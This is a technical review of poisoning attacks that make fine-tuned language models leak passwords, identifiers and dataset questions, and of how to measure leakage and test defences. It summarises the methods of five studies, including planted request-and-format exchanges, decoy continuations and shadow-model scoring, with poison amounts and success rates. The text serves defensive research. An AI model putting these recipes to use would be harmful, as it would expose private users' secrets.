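# Defences against the extraction of sensitive patterns from language models when training data is poisoned

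## How a language model leaks secrets and where an attacker can interfere

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It learns to do this by training on existing text, and it can retain parts of that text closely enough to reproduce them. If the text contains passwords, phone numbers or medical details, people who use the model may be able to recover them. The risk is greater if one of those people could add material to the training data before the model was trained.

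An email provider might offer a feature that suggests three short replies when a user opens a message. To build it, the provider takes a model that already handles general English and trains it further on its users' messages and replies. Some of these contain passwords, because people email passwords to themselves and each other. The provider first uses a program to remove email addresses and similar identifiers, but such programs mostly look for fixed patterns, and a password can look like an ordinary word. Before training, an attacker opens two accounts and sends messages between them, worded to make the finished model more likely to suggest replies containing other people's passwords. These messages enter the training data with everyone else's. Once the feature is available, the attacker uses it like any other customer and reads the suggestions.

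*Combing for Credentials* (Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) recreates this situation in the laboratory with two small models, Reddit conversations and simulated secrets. The attacker never breaks into the provider's computers or reads another user's mail.

### From prediction to memorisation

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write, it picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probability of a longer passage is therefore a product of many smaller steps, and the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that product. For a secret s of T tokens that follows an opening x, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, write:

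P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × P(s_T | x, s₁ … s_T₋₁)

loss(s | x) = −log P(s | x)

Suppose a password takes three tokens. A model trained without it might give each token a probability of one in a thousand, so the whole password has a probability of one in a billion and a loss of about 20.7 (in natural logarithms). A model that has memorised the password might give the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so the whole password has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of about 1.

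During training, a program works through the data in batches. For each batch, it calculates how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss on that batch, and then adjusts them slightly. Pretraining does this with an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller dataset, often only thousands of examples, to suit the model to a particular job. That dataset is frequently private, and *TRAP* (2026) lists patient records, hiring files, student essays and support tickets as examples. The procedure doesn't distinguish between a phrase that a company wants the model to learn and a password that it doesn't, because predicting either one better lowers the loss.

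A model memorises specific training text when it retains the text well enough to reproduce it or assign it unusually high probability. It generalises when it learns a pattern that holds beyond the training examples. The output alone does not always show which has happened. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can answer an arithmetic question correctly without having met that question in training. A model that reproduces a long random password must have memorised it, since no general rule leads to it. If the password is a popular one, however, the model may have learned it from a public list and not from the user whose mailbox is at stake.

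Repetition increases memorisation, which *FictionalQA* (2025) describes as the most widely corroborated result in this literature. Each occurrence of a text pushes the parameters towards the same continuation, and repeats matter because the rest of the training data pushes in other directions. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied both effects in Pythia, a family of openly documented research models. It estimated how much a text's own occurrences lowered its loss and how much other training text raised it again. For memorised passages that occurred more than five times, the other data kept eroding the memory, and fresh occurrences had to restore it. The models also memorised some passages that occurred five times or fewer. For these, the updates from other data were, on average, orthogonal to the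 memory and left it mostly intact. A secret that occurs once or twice is therefore at lower risk, but not necessarily safe.

Memorisation also depends on the size of the surrounding dataset. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on text into which they had inserted passages at controlled rates. Their results imply that a model memorises a password seen once better when the corpus is small, and that it can forget sensitive text that stops recurring. Both findings suggest that fine-tuning data is at greater risk. The dataset is small, trainers usually run through it several times, and fine-tuning comes last, so the model has little further training in which to forget. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models also emit more memorised text as they get larger and as the prompt (the text a user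 supplies) gets longer.

It is harder to explain why models memorise unusual text. The standard explanation comes from Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Most datasets have a long tail of rare and atypical examples. A model can predict a common example from similar ones, but when an example resembles no others, the model has to memorise it to get it right. Feldman's theory concerns the labels in classification tasks, though, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such proofs apply to more typical datasets. Experiments on text complicate the explanation further. In *Memory Dial* (2026), rare sequences gained most when the experimenters increased the pressure to memorise, but their loss never fell as low as that of frequent sequences.

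Both claims can hold because they rest on different measures. Feldman considers how much a prediction changes when one example is left out of training. *Memory Dial* compares how well the model predicts each sequence in absolute terms, so general fluency may explain part of the frequent sequences' lead. The relevant measure for a password is how much one person's record changes the prediction. A password can be both unpredictable and repeated, for example in a thread where every reply quotes the earlier messages.

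### Extraction, membership inference and poisoning

Extraction means recovering training text from a model through queries, and it is narrower than memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) limits extraction to training data that appears in a model's output, and counts as memorisation anything an examiner can reconstruct from the model by any means. A model can therefore hold a trace of a secret that no user ever gets it to print. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) treats the change from trace to recoverable secret as a separate subject of study.

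An attacker who can query a model repeatedly may extract a secret that a single query fails to reveal. Some systems always pick the most probable next token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Others draw tokens at random in proportion to their probability, so repeating a prompt can yield different text. If a secret has probability p of appearing on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 63 per cent for p = 1 per cent and N = 100.

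Membership inference, unlike extraction, tests whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or a guess at it. The test usually relies on the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text that the model was trained on. Stronger attacks train several shadow models, some with the record and some without, to learn what loss to expect in each case. Confirming that a record was in the training data can itself do harm. If the data came from the patients of one clinic, for instance, it shows that the person was a patient there. But it does not reveal a password that the attacker lacks. Morris and colleagues found settings in which membership inference was nearly always right while extraction recovered nothing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports no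 correlation between the success of membership inference and that of extraction.

In practice, an attacker can combine the tasks by having the model generate a lot of text and then using membership inference to pick out the pieces that probably came from the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) sets out to benchmark this combination. Where a secret has few possible values, the attacker can score each one instead of generating text. For example, a four-digit code has ten thousand possible values, and an attacker who can obtain the model's loss for each can rank them.

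That shortcut depends on knowing what the secret looks like, and many secrets appear in sensitive patterns. A sensitive pattern is a predictable text format that holds a secret, such as the word "password" followed by the password, or a meeting invitation that prints the passcode after a fixed label. Pattern extraction is an attack that recovers these secrets using only knowledge of the format, which is public.

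Poisoning means planting data in a training set, or tampering with training, to change what the model learns. Much of the research on poisoning concerns attackers who want a model to misbehave, for instance by producing insecure code. The attacks in this report aim to make the model leak other people's data. A model poisoned this way can still do its ordinary job well, so routine performance checks may not detect the attack.

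### Where an attacker interferes

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) divides poisoning by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies data that the victim trains on normally, while in model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure. Both can happen at more than one point in a model's history.

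An attacker can first interfere by planting text in the pretraining data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes the sources of this data as diverse and difficult to curate, and anyone can publish a web page. The private records arrive only later, when a company fine-tunes the model, so the planted text must have an effect that lasts until then.

Poisoning the fine-tuning data brings the attacker much closer to the secrets, since the planted examples and the private ones are in the same small dataset. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes two ways to plant examples. Some developers accept finished conversations from volunteers, which lets an attacker write both the questions and the answers. Others run a chatbot and keep what users type along with the chatbot's replies, which lets an attacker write only the questions.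 The email user with two accounts is in the stronger position because they write both sides of the exchange.

The attacker may also be whoever produced the base model, which many companies download from a public repository. The producer can alter the model's training so that it later leaks more of a company's data than usual, even if the company's own dataset is clean. Furukawa and Oprea note that companies can reduce this risk by getting base models from sources they trust. Al Mamun and colleagues consider a related attacker, who tampers with the loss function in the victim's own training run but cannot copy the private data out directly.

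An attacker can also interfere through federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a model jointly while each keeps its data on its own machines. Each participant trains a local copy and sends the changed parameters to a central server, which averages them and returns the joint model for the next round. A malicious participant controls all of its local training, including the loss function, so it can do more than someone who only contributes text. Its influence is limited because the server usually weights participants by how much data they hold, so one with 2 per cent of the data gets 2 per cent of the weight in the average. It also cannot choose when the participant holding the target secret takes part.

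### What an attacker sees

Once the model is running, the attacker with the least access is a customer of a restricted service. In the reply-suggestion case, the user submits a message and gets three suggested replies. The service's front end removes any end-of-message marker the user types and adds its own at the end, so the user cannot write the opening of a reply and have the model finish it. Jayaraman and colleagues chose this setting because earlier attacks assumed freer access than such a product gives.

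An attacker with free prompts can send the model any text and read its output, roughly like a programmer who pays for direct access. If the words that came before a secret in the training data are known or easy to guess, the attacker can enter them as a prompt and let the model continue. Many commercial models return only the generated text.

An attacker who can see token probabilities and losses can test a candidate secret even if the model would never print it. The attacker can also compare the fine-tuned model's scores with those of its base model to see what fine-tuning changed. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters has this access, with no limit on queries. Jayaraman and colleagues use a comparison setting called the Model API, where the attacker can choose prompts freely, see output probabilities and query the base model.

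An attacker's point of entry can be combined with almost any level of access to the model's output. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker contributes a small share of the fine-tuning data, does not know which base model the company uses and reads only text. Al Mamun and colleagues pair several points of entry with both text queries and loss queries. A defence that works against one combination may not help against another. For example, hiding token probabilities does not hinder the email user, who never had access to them, and screening users' messages cannot repair a base model that was altered before the company obtained it.

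### Defences by stage

Some well-known privacy techniques do not address leakage from a trained model. *Privacy in Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) surveys cryptographic methods that let several data owners compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. These methods protect the data while the computation runs, but a model trained with them can still leak what it has memorised, as can a model trained with federated learning.

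The relevant defences act at different stages, and a single study may compare defences from more than one stage. For example, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks changes to training alongside repairs to the trained model.

| Stage | Main defences | What they act on |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Scrubbing (finding and removing or masking personal data); deduplication (removing repeated or nearly repeated text) | The secrets themselves and how often they occur |
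| Screening of contributions | Filters for planted examples; checks on participants' updates in federated learning | The attacker's material before it shapes the model |
| Training | Stopping early; limiting the size of each update; differential privacy (a mathematical limit on one record's influence) | How much the model retains of any record |
| Choice of base model | Trusted suppliers; inspection before fine-tuning | Tampering that happened before the company's own training |
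| Deployment | Limits on queries and on access to probabilities; output filters; editing the model to remove particular memories | What an attacker can get out of the finished model |

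## How poisoned training data increases leakage

An attacker who plants text in a training set has usually never seen the secret they want, so the planted text cannot contain it. Instead, the text can change what the model writes in response to a request, or how strongly it memorises other people's records. Five studies published between 2022 and 2026 describe different attacks of this kind. Each attack depends on something a defender might be able to remove, such as repeated copies of the secret, opening words the attacker already knows, access to the model's loss or a large number of queries.

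### Linking a request to a format

In the reply-suggestion case, the attacker is an email user who cannot start a reply for the model to finish, so they need a message that makes the model write out a sensitive pattern from the beginning. Jayaraman and colleagues create one by planting exchanges in the training data in which the message asks for a type of secret and the reply lists invented values in the usual format. Training on these exchanges links the request to the format. When the attacker later sends the request, the model replies in that format and fills it with values it learned in training. Some of these values are invented, but others are real, because the model has also memorised replies in which somebody else's password appeared in the same format.

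The researchers tested this on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and Bert2Bert, with 247 million. They inserted 100 secrets of each type into 100,000 pairs of messages and replies from Reddit, then fine-tuned both models on the result. The secrets were email names (the part of an address before the @ sign), passwords from a public list of the 10,000 most common, passphrases of three random words, and login credentials that paired an email name with a password or passphrase. Each secret appeared in one, five or ten replies. The attacker planted five exchanges, or 0.005 per cent of the training set, and later sent 20 variants of the request. The service returned three suggestions each time, and only exact matches counted as successes.

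With ten copies of each secret in the data, the attacker recovered 37 of the 100 passwords from GPT-2, along with 22 email names and 17 pairs of email name and password. A single query was enough for 10 passwords, 6 email names and 2 pairs. Bert2Bert leaked 41 passwords.

Chance explains little of this. If each of the 60 suggestions contained five passwords, the attacker would see 300 candidates, and 300 random picks from the public list would match about three of the 100 targets. A model might do somewhat better by suggesting the most common passwords more often. But passphrases, which are not on any such list, were also among the easiest secrets to recover.

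When the model was trained without the five poisoning exchanges, 20 queries to the service recovered no login credentials. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that no natural message would lead a model to reply with an email name and a password together, so the attacker has to create the link. When each secret occurred five times, the attacker recovered a significant number of secrets from the poisoned models and nothing meaningful from the unpoisoned ones.

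When each secret occurred only once, the attacker recovered none through the service, with or without poisoning, even though the training was unusually favourable to memorisation. The models went through the data ten times, so GPT-2 trained on a secret with ten copies about a hundred times. It had performed best on unseen text after the second pass, and a model stopped there would also have leaked less, as a later section explains.

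The result also depended on how the service picked suggestions and how much poison the attacker planted. The attacker recovered 37 passwords from GPT-2 with random sampling, which produced the figures above, but 15 with beam search, which keeps the few most probable continuations and tends to return near-duplicates. The researchers tried 1, 5, 10 and 50 planted exchanges, and 5 consistently worked best. With too many, a model may memorise the invented values and repeat those.

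In the Model API setting, where the attacker has freer access, the attacker recovered 41 passwords and 27 pairs of email name and password with 20 queries to a poisoned GPT-2. Without poisoning, the attacker needed 1,000 queries to recover 39 passwords and obtained only 11 pairs. For passwords, poisoning mainly reduced the number of queries needed. This helps the attacker because fewer queries produce fewer wrong candidates, and many websites lock an account after several failed logins.

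### Making the true value stand out

An attacker who can see the model's loss can rank all one million values of a six-digit secret and try the most probable first. The difficulty is that some numbers, such as 123456, are probable in any model, whatever secrets it trained on. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, dealt with this by training shadow models without the secret and subtracting their average score from the target model's:

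score(c) = log f(p + c) − (1/N) × [log g₁(p + c) + … + log g_N(p + c)]

Here p is the text before the secret, c is a candidate for the secret, f gives the target model's probability for p and c together, and g₁ to g_N give the same probability for each of the N shadow models. The true secret scores high because only the target model was trained on it, while a popular number scores low because every model assigns it a high probability.

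Poisoning widens that gap by making the real record influence the model's behaviour as much as possible. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the principle with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item by majority vote among the most similar training examples. An attacker can plant examples around a target to bring the vote so close to a tie that the target's own vote decides it. The label then reveals whether the target was in the training set. Planting many copies of a guess would not help the attacker, because the model would then assign the guess a high probability whether or not it was right.

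An attacker can make a language model leak more by planting many copies of the text that comes before the secret, followed by a wrong continuation. The model learns to predict the wrong continuation and assigns a very low probability to every possible secret. Training on the real record then raises the probability of the true secret further above the others than it would without the poisoning.

The researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 on WikiText-2, which contains about three million tokens from Wikipedia. They inserted canaries (artificial secrets), each consisting of a 125-token opening and a random six-digit number. They used 45 models with 45 canaries in each, which let them average over 2,025 combinations of opening and number. The table shows the results as exposure, a score on which each extra bit halves the number of guesses the attacker needs.

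| What the attacker does | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Ranks candidates by the target model's loss | 3.1 bits |
| Also poisons the data and chooses the opening, without shadow models | 7.3 bits |
| Uses shadow models, without poisoning | 7.4 bits |
| Uses shadow models and poisons a fixed opening | 9.2 bits |
| Uses shadow models, poisons the data and chooses the opening | 11.4 bits |

In the study's best-known result, the median number of guesses needed to extract a canary fell from 9,018 to 230. The first figure is for an attack that already used shadow models but no poisoning, and the second is for the strongest attack in the table. The proportion of canaries found within 100 guesses rose from 10 to 42 per cent. To achieve this, the attacker planted 64 passages, about 0.3 per cent of the dataset, and also chose the text before the victim's secret. Secrets leaked more after source code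 or random tokens than after ordinary Wikipedia sentences, because code and random tokens were hard for the model to predict.

An attacker could choose the opening by designing a form that other people fill in, or perhaps by messaging the victim just before they write the secret. Often neither is possible. If the opening is fixed, poisoning adds 1.8 bits, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5, far less than the headline 39-fold reduction.

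Poisoning increased exposure only when the attacker knew at least eight tokens (about six English words) of the text preceding the secret. Many sensitive patterns have less fixed text than that. The word "password" alone would not be enough, but the standard wording of an automated email might be.

Poisoning also increases leakage outside language models. With eight planted examples, Tramèr and colleagues raised the share of training images they could identify from 7 to 59 per cent, while misidentifying only 0.1 per cent of other images as training data. Poisoning had the greatest effect on the examples that had been safest. Unusual records are normally the easiest to identify, but planted data can make an ordinary record behave like an unusual one. A privacy check on typical records in a clean dataset may therefore underestimate the risk once an attacker contributes data.

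### Training a model to memorise a kind of secret

The planted text can also take effect before the secret enters the training data. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that fine-tunes a model on employees' emails and internal documents. The attacker plants short, ordinary-looking passages that resemble a private record and end with an invented number. As the model trains on these passages, it gets faster at memorising numbers that follow similar text. It can then memorise the number in a real record after seeing that record only once or twice.

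The researchers used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and secrets that were usually 12 digits long. In the standard setting, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on the poison and then on a collection of company emails that contained the secret twice, 100 updates apart. The attacker prompted the model with the text before the secret and succeeded only if the model produced every digit. The researchers repeated each test at least 100 times, each time with a new model and a new secret, so a rate of 40 per cent means that the attacker succeeded in 40 per cent of these runs. Jayaraman and colleagues instead counted how many of 100 secrets leaked from one model.

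Without poisoning, the attack never succeeded. With it, the rate depended heavily on what the attacker knew when writing the planted text:

- An attacker who knew nothing about the record and planted 50 unrelated sentences recovered the secret in about 10 per cent of runs.
- An attacker who knew that the record would contain a short biography, and planted one of an unrelated historical figure, reached about 40 per cent.
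- An attacker who knew the exact text before the secret succeeded in about two thirds of runs with only 25 planted passages.

Panda and colleagues found that the attacker extracted the secret in 10 to 80 per cent of runs, depending on the attacker's knowledge and how often the secret was repeated. A second copy of the secret raised the rate by about 20 percentage points, often more than doubling it. Length mattered less than one might expect. The attacker recovered a 21-digit number in at most 1 per cent of runs when it occurred once in the training data, but in nearly 20 per cent when it occurred twice.

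The planted numbers differed from the secrets, so they alone cannot explain these results. The model also seems to have learned more than a link between one exact opening and one number, because extraction improved when the researchers changed details such as the person's name, age and employer in the final prompt. An attacker who knows only the template of a record can therefore do better than one who repeats its exact wording. As in the reply-suggestion attack, too much poison could reduce extraction because the model memorised the invented digits. A small change to the planted wording prevented this, and success then kept rising as the number of planted passages increased to 500.

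Models that were larger or further through pretraining were more vulnerable. Panda and colleagues attribute both effects to the model's better grasp of ordinary text, because a model that already predicts the surrounding emails well can learn the secret faster. If they are right, improving a model's general ability would increase the risk.

To test whether poison planted during pretraining still works when a company later adds its own data, the researchers took a model about a third of the way through pretraining and trained it on 50 poisoned passages, then on clean Wikipedia text, and finally on the secret. After 10,000 clean updates, the attack succeeded in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with just under 10 per cent for a model that had finished pretraining. A figure caption gives 100,000 clean updates, but the main text repeatedly gives 10,000, which is the safer figure.

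The model forgot the secret itself much sooner, with extraction falling to zero after about 1,000 clean updates. In most experiments, the researchers assumed that the attacker could prompt the model at every step of training, including just after it saw the secret, which a real attacker could rarely do. A secret near the end of fine-tuning is thus at greater risk than one near the beginning, unless the company trains on its data several times, which refreshes the memory. In all the experiments the poison came before the secret, and the researchers warn that similar poison arriving afterwards might make the model forget the secret. An attacker can ensure that the poison comes first by poisoning the pretraining data, but not by contributing to a shuffled fine-tuning dataset.

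### Raising the loss around a secret

In the *Truth Serum* attack, the planted text makes the true value stand out in a ranking, but the model still gives the wrong continuation a higher probability and will probably print that. Al Mamun and colleagues set out to make the model print the secret. Suppose a training record gives a person's name followed by their nine-digit social security number, and the attacker knows everything except the number. The attacker plants decoys with the same opening but different numbers, and tries to raise the model's loss on them. Ordinary training on the real record lowers the loss on the true number. The true number then has a much lower loss than the values around it and becomes the most probable completion.

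An attacker who controls the training procedure can directly make each update increase the loss on the decoys. Ordinary training on a decoy lowers its loss, so an attacker who only contributes data has to alter the text in front of the decoy. The attacker looks for altered text such that training the model to predict the decoy after it also makes the decoy less likely after the original text. Finding such text requires a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect and that has the same architecture as the victim's.

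Al Mamun and colleagues targeted 100 artificial secrets at once, including social security and credit card numbers, in nine language models. They trained each model for 20 passes through the data and measured the probability it assigned to each secret when prompted with the correct opening. A probability of 0.10 gives an attacker about a 65 per cent chance of seeing the secret in ten samples, and 0.50 gives a 75 per cent chance in two samples.

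| Model (parameters) | Above 0.10 without poisoning | Above 0.10 with planted data | Above 0.30 with planted data | Above 0.50 with planted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million) | 2% | 92% | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | 3% | 94% | 74% | 57% |
| GPT-Neo (125 million) | 2% | 95% | 76% | 60% |
| Pythia (160 million) | 6% | 98% | 79% | 64% |
| OPT (250 million) | 10% | 100% | 83% | 70% |
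| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 15% | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The paper's introduction gives 86 per cent as the highest data-only rate for language models, which does not match these results. The table also does not isolate the effect of size, because the researchers trained the Llama models on different data and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Within the six smaller models, however, leakage rose steadily with size at every threshold.

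The same approach worked on models that read both images and text. With planted data alone, between 83 and 90 per cent of the secrets in medical forms had a probability above 0.50. Attackers who could change the loss function did better on the smaller language models, with at least 99 per cent of secrets above 0.50 on all nine. In federated learning, one malicious participant out of ten could get between 83 and 100 per cent of secrets above that level. In all these settings, the poisoned models scored close to the unpoisoned ones on standard reasoning tests.

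The attack requires a fairly precise number of planted examples. In a test with a single target on GPT-2 Small, 100 examples raised the probability of the secret from 0.003 to 0.44. Fifty raised it only to 0.09, and 500 or 1,000 were also less effective than 100. The attack depended on the ratio between the loss on the secret and the average loss on the values around it, and too many planted examples moved this ratio outside the range in which the attack worked.

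Using 100 poisoned examples per secret can also add a lot of text to the training data. The Llama models trained on about 51,000 question-and-answer examples. If the attacker used 100 poisoned examples for each of the 100 targets, the total was 10,000, or about a sixth of the combined data. An attacker with one target needs far fewer, but must know the exact opening of that person's record.

It is unclear whether the attacker can build the decoys without knowing the secret. Al Mamun and colleagues state that the attacker knows only the format, and their worked example puts random numbers after the opening. However, their formal definition draws decoys from the secret's neighbourhood, which contains the values that differ from it in at most k positions. If the secret is a nine-digit number and k is nine, the neighbourhood includes every other nine-digit number, so the attacker can generate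 decoys without knowing the secret. If k is one or two, every decoy must be nearly identical to the secret, so the attacker would already have to know it.

The paper does not give the value of k for its experiments. The difference could be large, because 100 random numbers out of a billion would almost never fall close to the secret, so the attack would work only if they raised the loss across the whole range. The worked example suggests that they did, but a replication in which the decoy writer has no access to the secrets would provide much stronger evidence.

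### Linking topics to training questions

All the attacks described so far seek a short secret in a known kind of text. Furukawa and Oprea consider an attacker who wants whatever other people contributed to a fine-tuning dataset and doesn't know how any of it begins. The attacker targets the questions in a question-and-answer dataset. With these, they can query the finished model, collect its answers and rebuild a dataset that the company may have paid a great deal to assemble.

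The attacker knows only the subject of the dataset, for example mathematics, and divides it into topics. They contribute ordinary questions with answers, and for each one they plant a second exchange in which a user asks for a question on that topic and the reply is the original question. Questions in such a dataset normally appear on the user's side of the conversation, but the planted exchanges train the model to produce them as replies. Furukawa and Oprea found that the model also becomes more likely to produce other people's questions, especially those that resemble the planted ones.

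After the company releases the model, the attacker asks it for questions on each topic and samples many replies. To save queries, the attacker scores the replies with their own small model and concentrates on topics where the replies are hard for that model to predict. A question that any model could generate is easy to predict, so a surprising one is more likely to come from the private data. This refinement brought only modest gains.

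The main experiments used four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,040 honest examples and 100 planted ones. The datasets were OpenMathInstruct, which contains mathematics problems, and AceReason, which also includes coding tasks. The attacker had a list of about 400 mathematics and coding topics and collected an average of 100 replies per topic. A question counted as recovered if at least one reply reproduced it almost word for word.

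| Model | OpenMathInstruct, clean | OpenMathInstruct, poisoned | AceReason, clean | AceReason, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 6.48% | 1.19% | 1.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% | 2.77% | 1.90% | 6.07% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% | 4.47% | 1.21% | 5.53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% | 8.44% | 1.84% | 2.59% |

Poisoning increased extraction in all eight cases, but by very different amounts. On Qwen2.5-7B with AceReason, extraction rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and with 50 planted examples the rate fell below that of the clean model. On Qwen2.5-14B with OpenMathInstruct, the extraction rate was 8.84 per cent with 50 planted examples and 11.3 per cent with 200.

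On a third dataset, Finance Alpaca, poisoning raised extraction from Llama and Mistral but lowered it for both Qwen models. The dataset's questions average only 12 tokens, and the base models could produce similar ones before fine-tuning, so it is harder to tell whether a match comes from the private data or is a question that many people might ask.

A company cannot assume that adding clean fine-tuning data will protect it from the attack. Furukawa and Oprea kept the number of poisoned examples at 100 and increased the fine-tuning dataset from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. Extraction from the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 6.5 and 7.5 per cent, while extraction from the clean model fell to 0.9 per cent. More queries increased extraction from the same poisoned model. With an average of 1,000 replies per topic, they recovered 19.3 per cent of the OpenMathInstruct questions.

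The attacker had an advantage in the main results because the planted questions came from the same dataset as the targets. A real contributor would have to write questions of the same style and difficulty. Furukawa and Oprea also tested the weaker attacker who works through a chatbot, and had the chatbot write both the questions and the answers. On Qwen2.5-14B with OpenMathInstruct, this attacker recovered 3.49 per cent of the questions, compared with 8.44 per cent for the stronger one and 2.38 per cent without poisoning. In these tests, they trained the models to predict questions as well as answers. When they trained on answers alone, poisoning made little difference to near-verbatim extraction.

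None of these experiments recovered a password or a phone number. The matching rule allows small changes in wording, which hardly affect the value of a mathematics question but would make a password useless. The study is better evidence about dataset theft and personal details that people include in long questions than about short random secrets.

### What carries over to newer models

The rates from GPT-2, Bert2Bert and Pythia are now mainly of historical interest, but later work supports some of the mechanisms behind them. Furukawa and Oprea's planted exchanges closely resemble those of Jayaraman and colleagues. In both, a request is followed by a reply that has the form of the data the attacker wants. The 2026 experiments show that this still works on models released in 2024, even when the attacker sees only text output and plants a small share of the data. They do not show that these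 models would reveal passwords at the rates found in GPT-2.

Al Mamun and colleagues also provide newer evidence for the idea in *Truth Serum* that training on wrong continuations of a known opening can expose the right one. Their method and measure differ too much from those in *Truth Serum* for the study to count as a replication, and the question about the decoys remains open. Neither 2026 study tested the most distinctive claim by Panda and colleagues, that poison in the pretraining data can affect secrets introduced thousands of updates later.

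Evidence on model size is also incomplete. Panda and colleagues found more leakage in larger Pythia models, and the poisoned Qwen2.5-14B leaked more than Qwen2.5-7B on OpenMathInstruct and AceReason but less on Finance Alpaca. No model in the five studies has more than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For poisoned base models, the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments used smaller models and that nobody has yet verified whether the results transfer to larger ones.

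The table sets out what an attacker needs for the main results of each study.

| Study | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must plant | What the attacker must query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayaraman and colleagues | The format of the secret, which must occur several times in the data | 5 exchanges among 100,000 | 20 messages, with three text suggestions each |
| Tramèr and colleagues | At least eight tokens before the secret and its possible values; for the best result, the attacker also chooses the opening and trains shadow models | 64 passages, about 0.3% of the dataset | The model's loss on all one million candidates |
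| Panda and colleagues | Nothing about the record for a rate of about 10%; its general kind for about 40% | Tens of short passages, before the secret arrives | Text completions of a prompt that resembles the record, soon after the model trains on it |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | The exact opening and the model's architecture; possibly values close to the secret | 100 examples per secret | About two to ten text completions per secret, depending on its probability |
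| Furukawa and Oprea | The subject of the dataset | 50 to 200 examples beside 5,040 honest ones | An average of 100 text replies for each topic on a list of about 400 |

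## How leakage is measured and what makes a test fair

A fair test of a defence has to show that an attack makes the model leak secrets without the defence, and fewer secrets with it. Experimenters mostly use canaries, which are secrets they insert into the training data themselves, because they know exactly which ones the data contains and how many times each appears. They choose the canaries and the number of copies of each, add the attacker's poison, train the model with and without the defence, query it and score the output. Choices at each step can make the same defence look strong or weak.

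### From canaries to queries

A good canary is a value that the model is very unlikely to produce without having trained on it. Random six-digit numbers are convenient because they have a million equally likely values, which makes the odds of a lucky guess easy to calculate. Jayaraman and colleagues preferred secrets that look like the ones people really email, such as common passwords, although a model can produce a common password by luck. They put each secret at a random place in a reply. They also kept only canaries and poison that would pass their scrubber, so they cut email addresses off before the @ sign. Tests with such canaries can measure what leaks after scrubbing, but not how well a scrubber works.

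*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a way to generate canaries automatically. A language model writes them with its randomness turned up, from a prompt that gives only the basic format of the private data, so the experimenter never has to look at real records. The best amount of randomness depended on how many parameters the fine-tuning method added to the model. The best canary also depends on what the company releases. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that canaries suited to testing a model differ from those suited to testing artificial text the model has written, because canaries for testing the text must also influence what the model writes.

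Testers must also choose how many copies of each secret to insert. Jayaraman and colleagues put each copy in a different conversation, as when somebody's address appears in several email threads. With ten copies of 100 secrets, 1,000 of the 100,000 replies contained a secret in the same format. There were 200 times as many of these replies as poisoned exchanges, so the canaries may themselves have helped the model learn the format.

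Adding poison or canaries also makes the dataset larger, which can lengthen training. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing ordinary examples with canaries, so that every model trains on the same number of examples. The same precaution makes sense for poison, with harmless examples in the clean dataset where the poisoned one has the attacker's. Replacement does not remove every difference, since more canaries leave fewer ordinary examples. In one of the paper's experiments, canaries eventually made up 46 per cent of the training data.

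### Four versions of the model

To separate the effect of the defence from the effect of the poison, the experimenter has to train at least four models.

| | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | How much leaks without an attacker | Whether the attack works in this setting |
| **Defence** | How much ordinary leakage the defence leaves | How much leaks when the attacker faces the defence |

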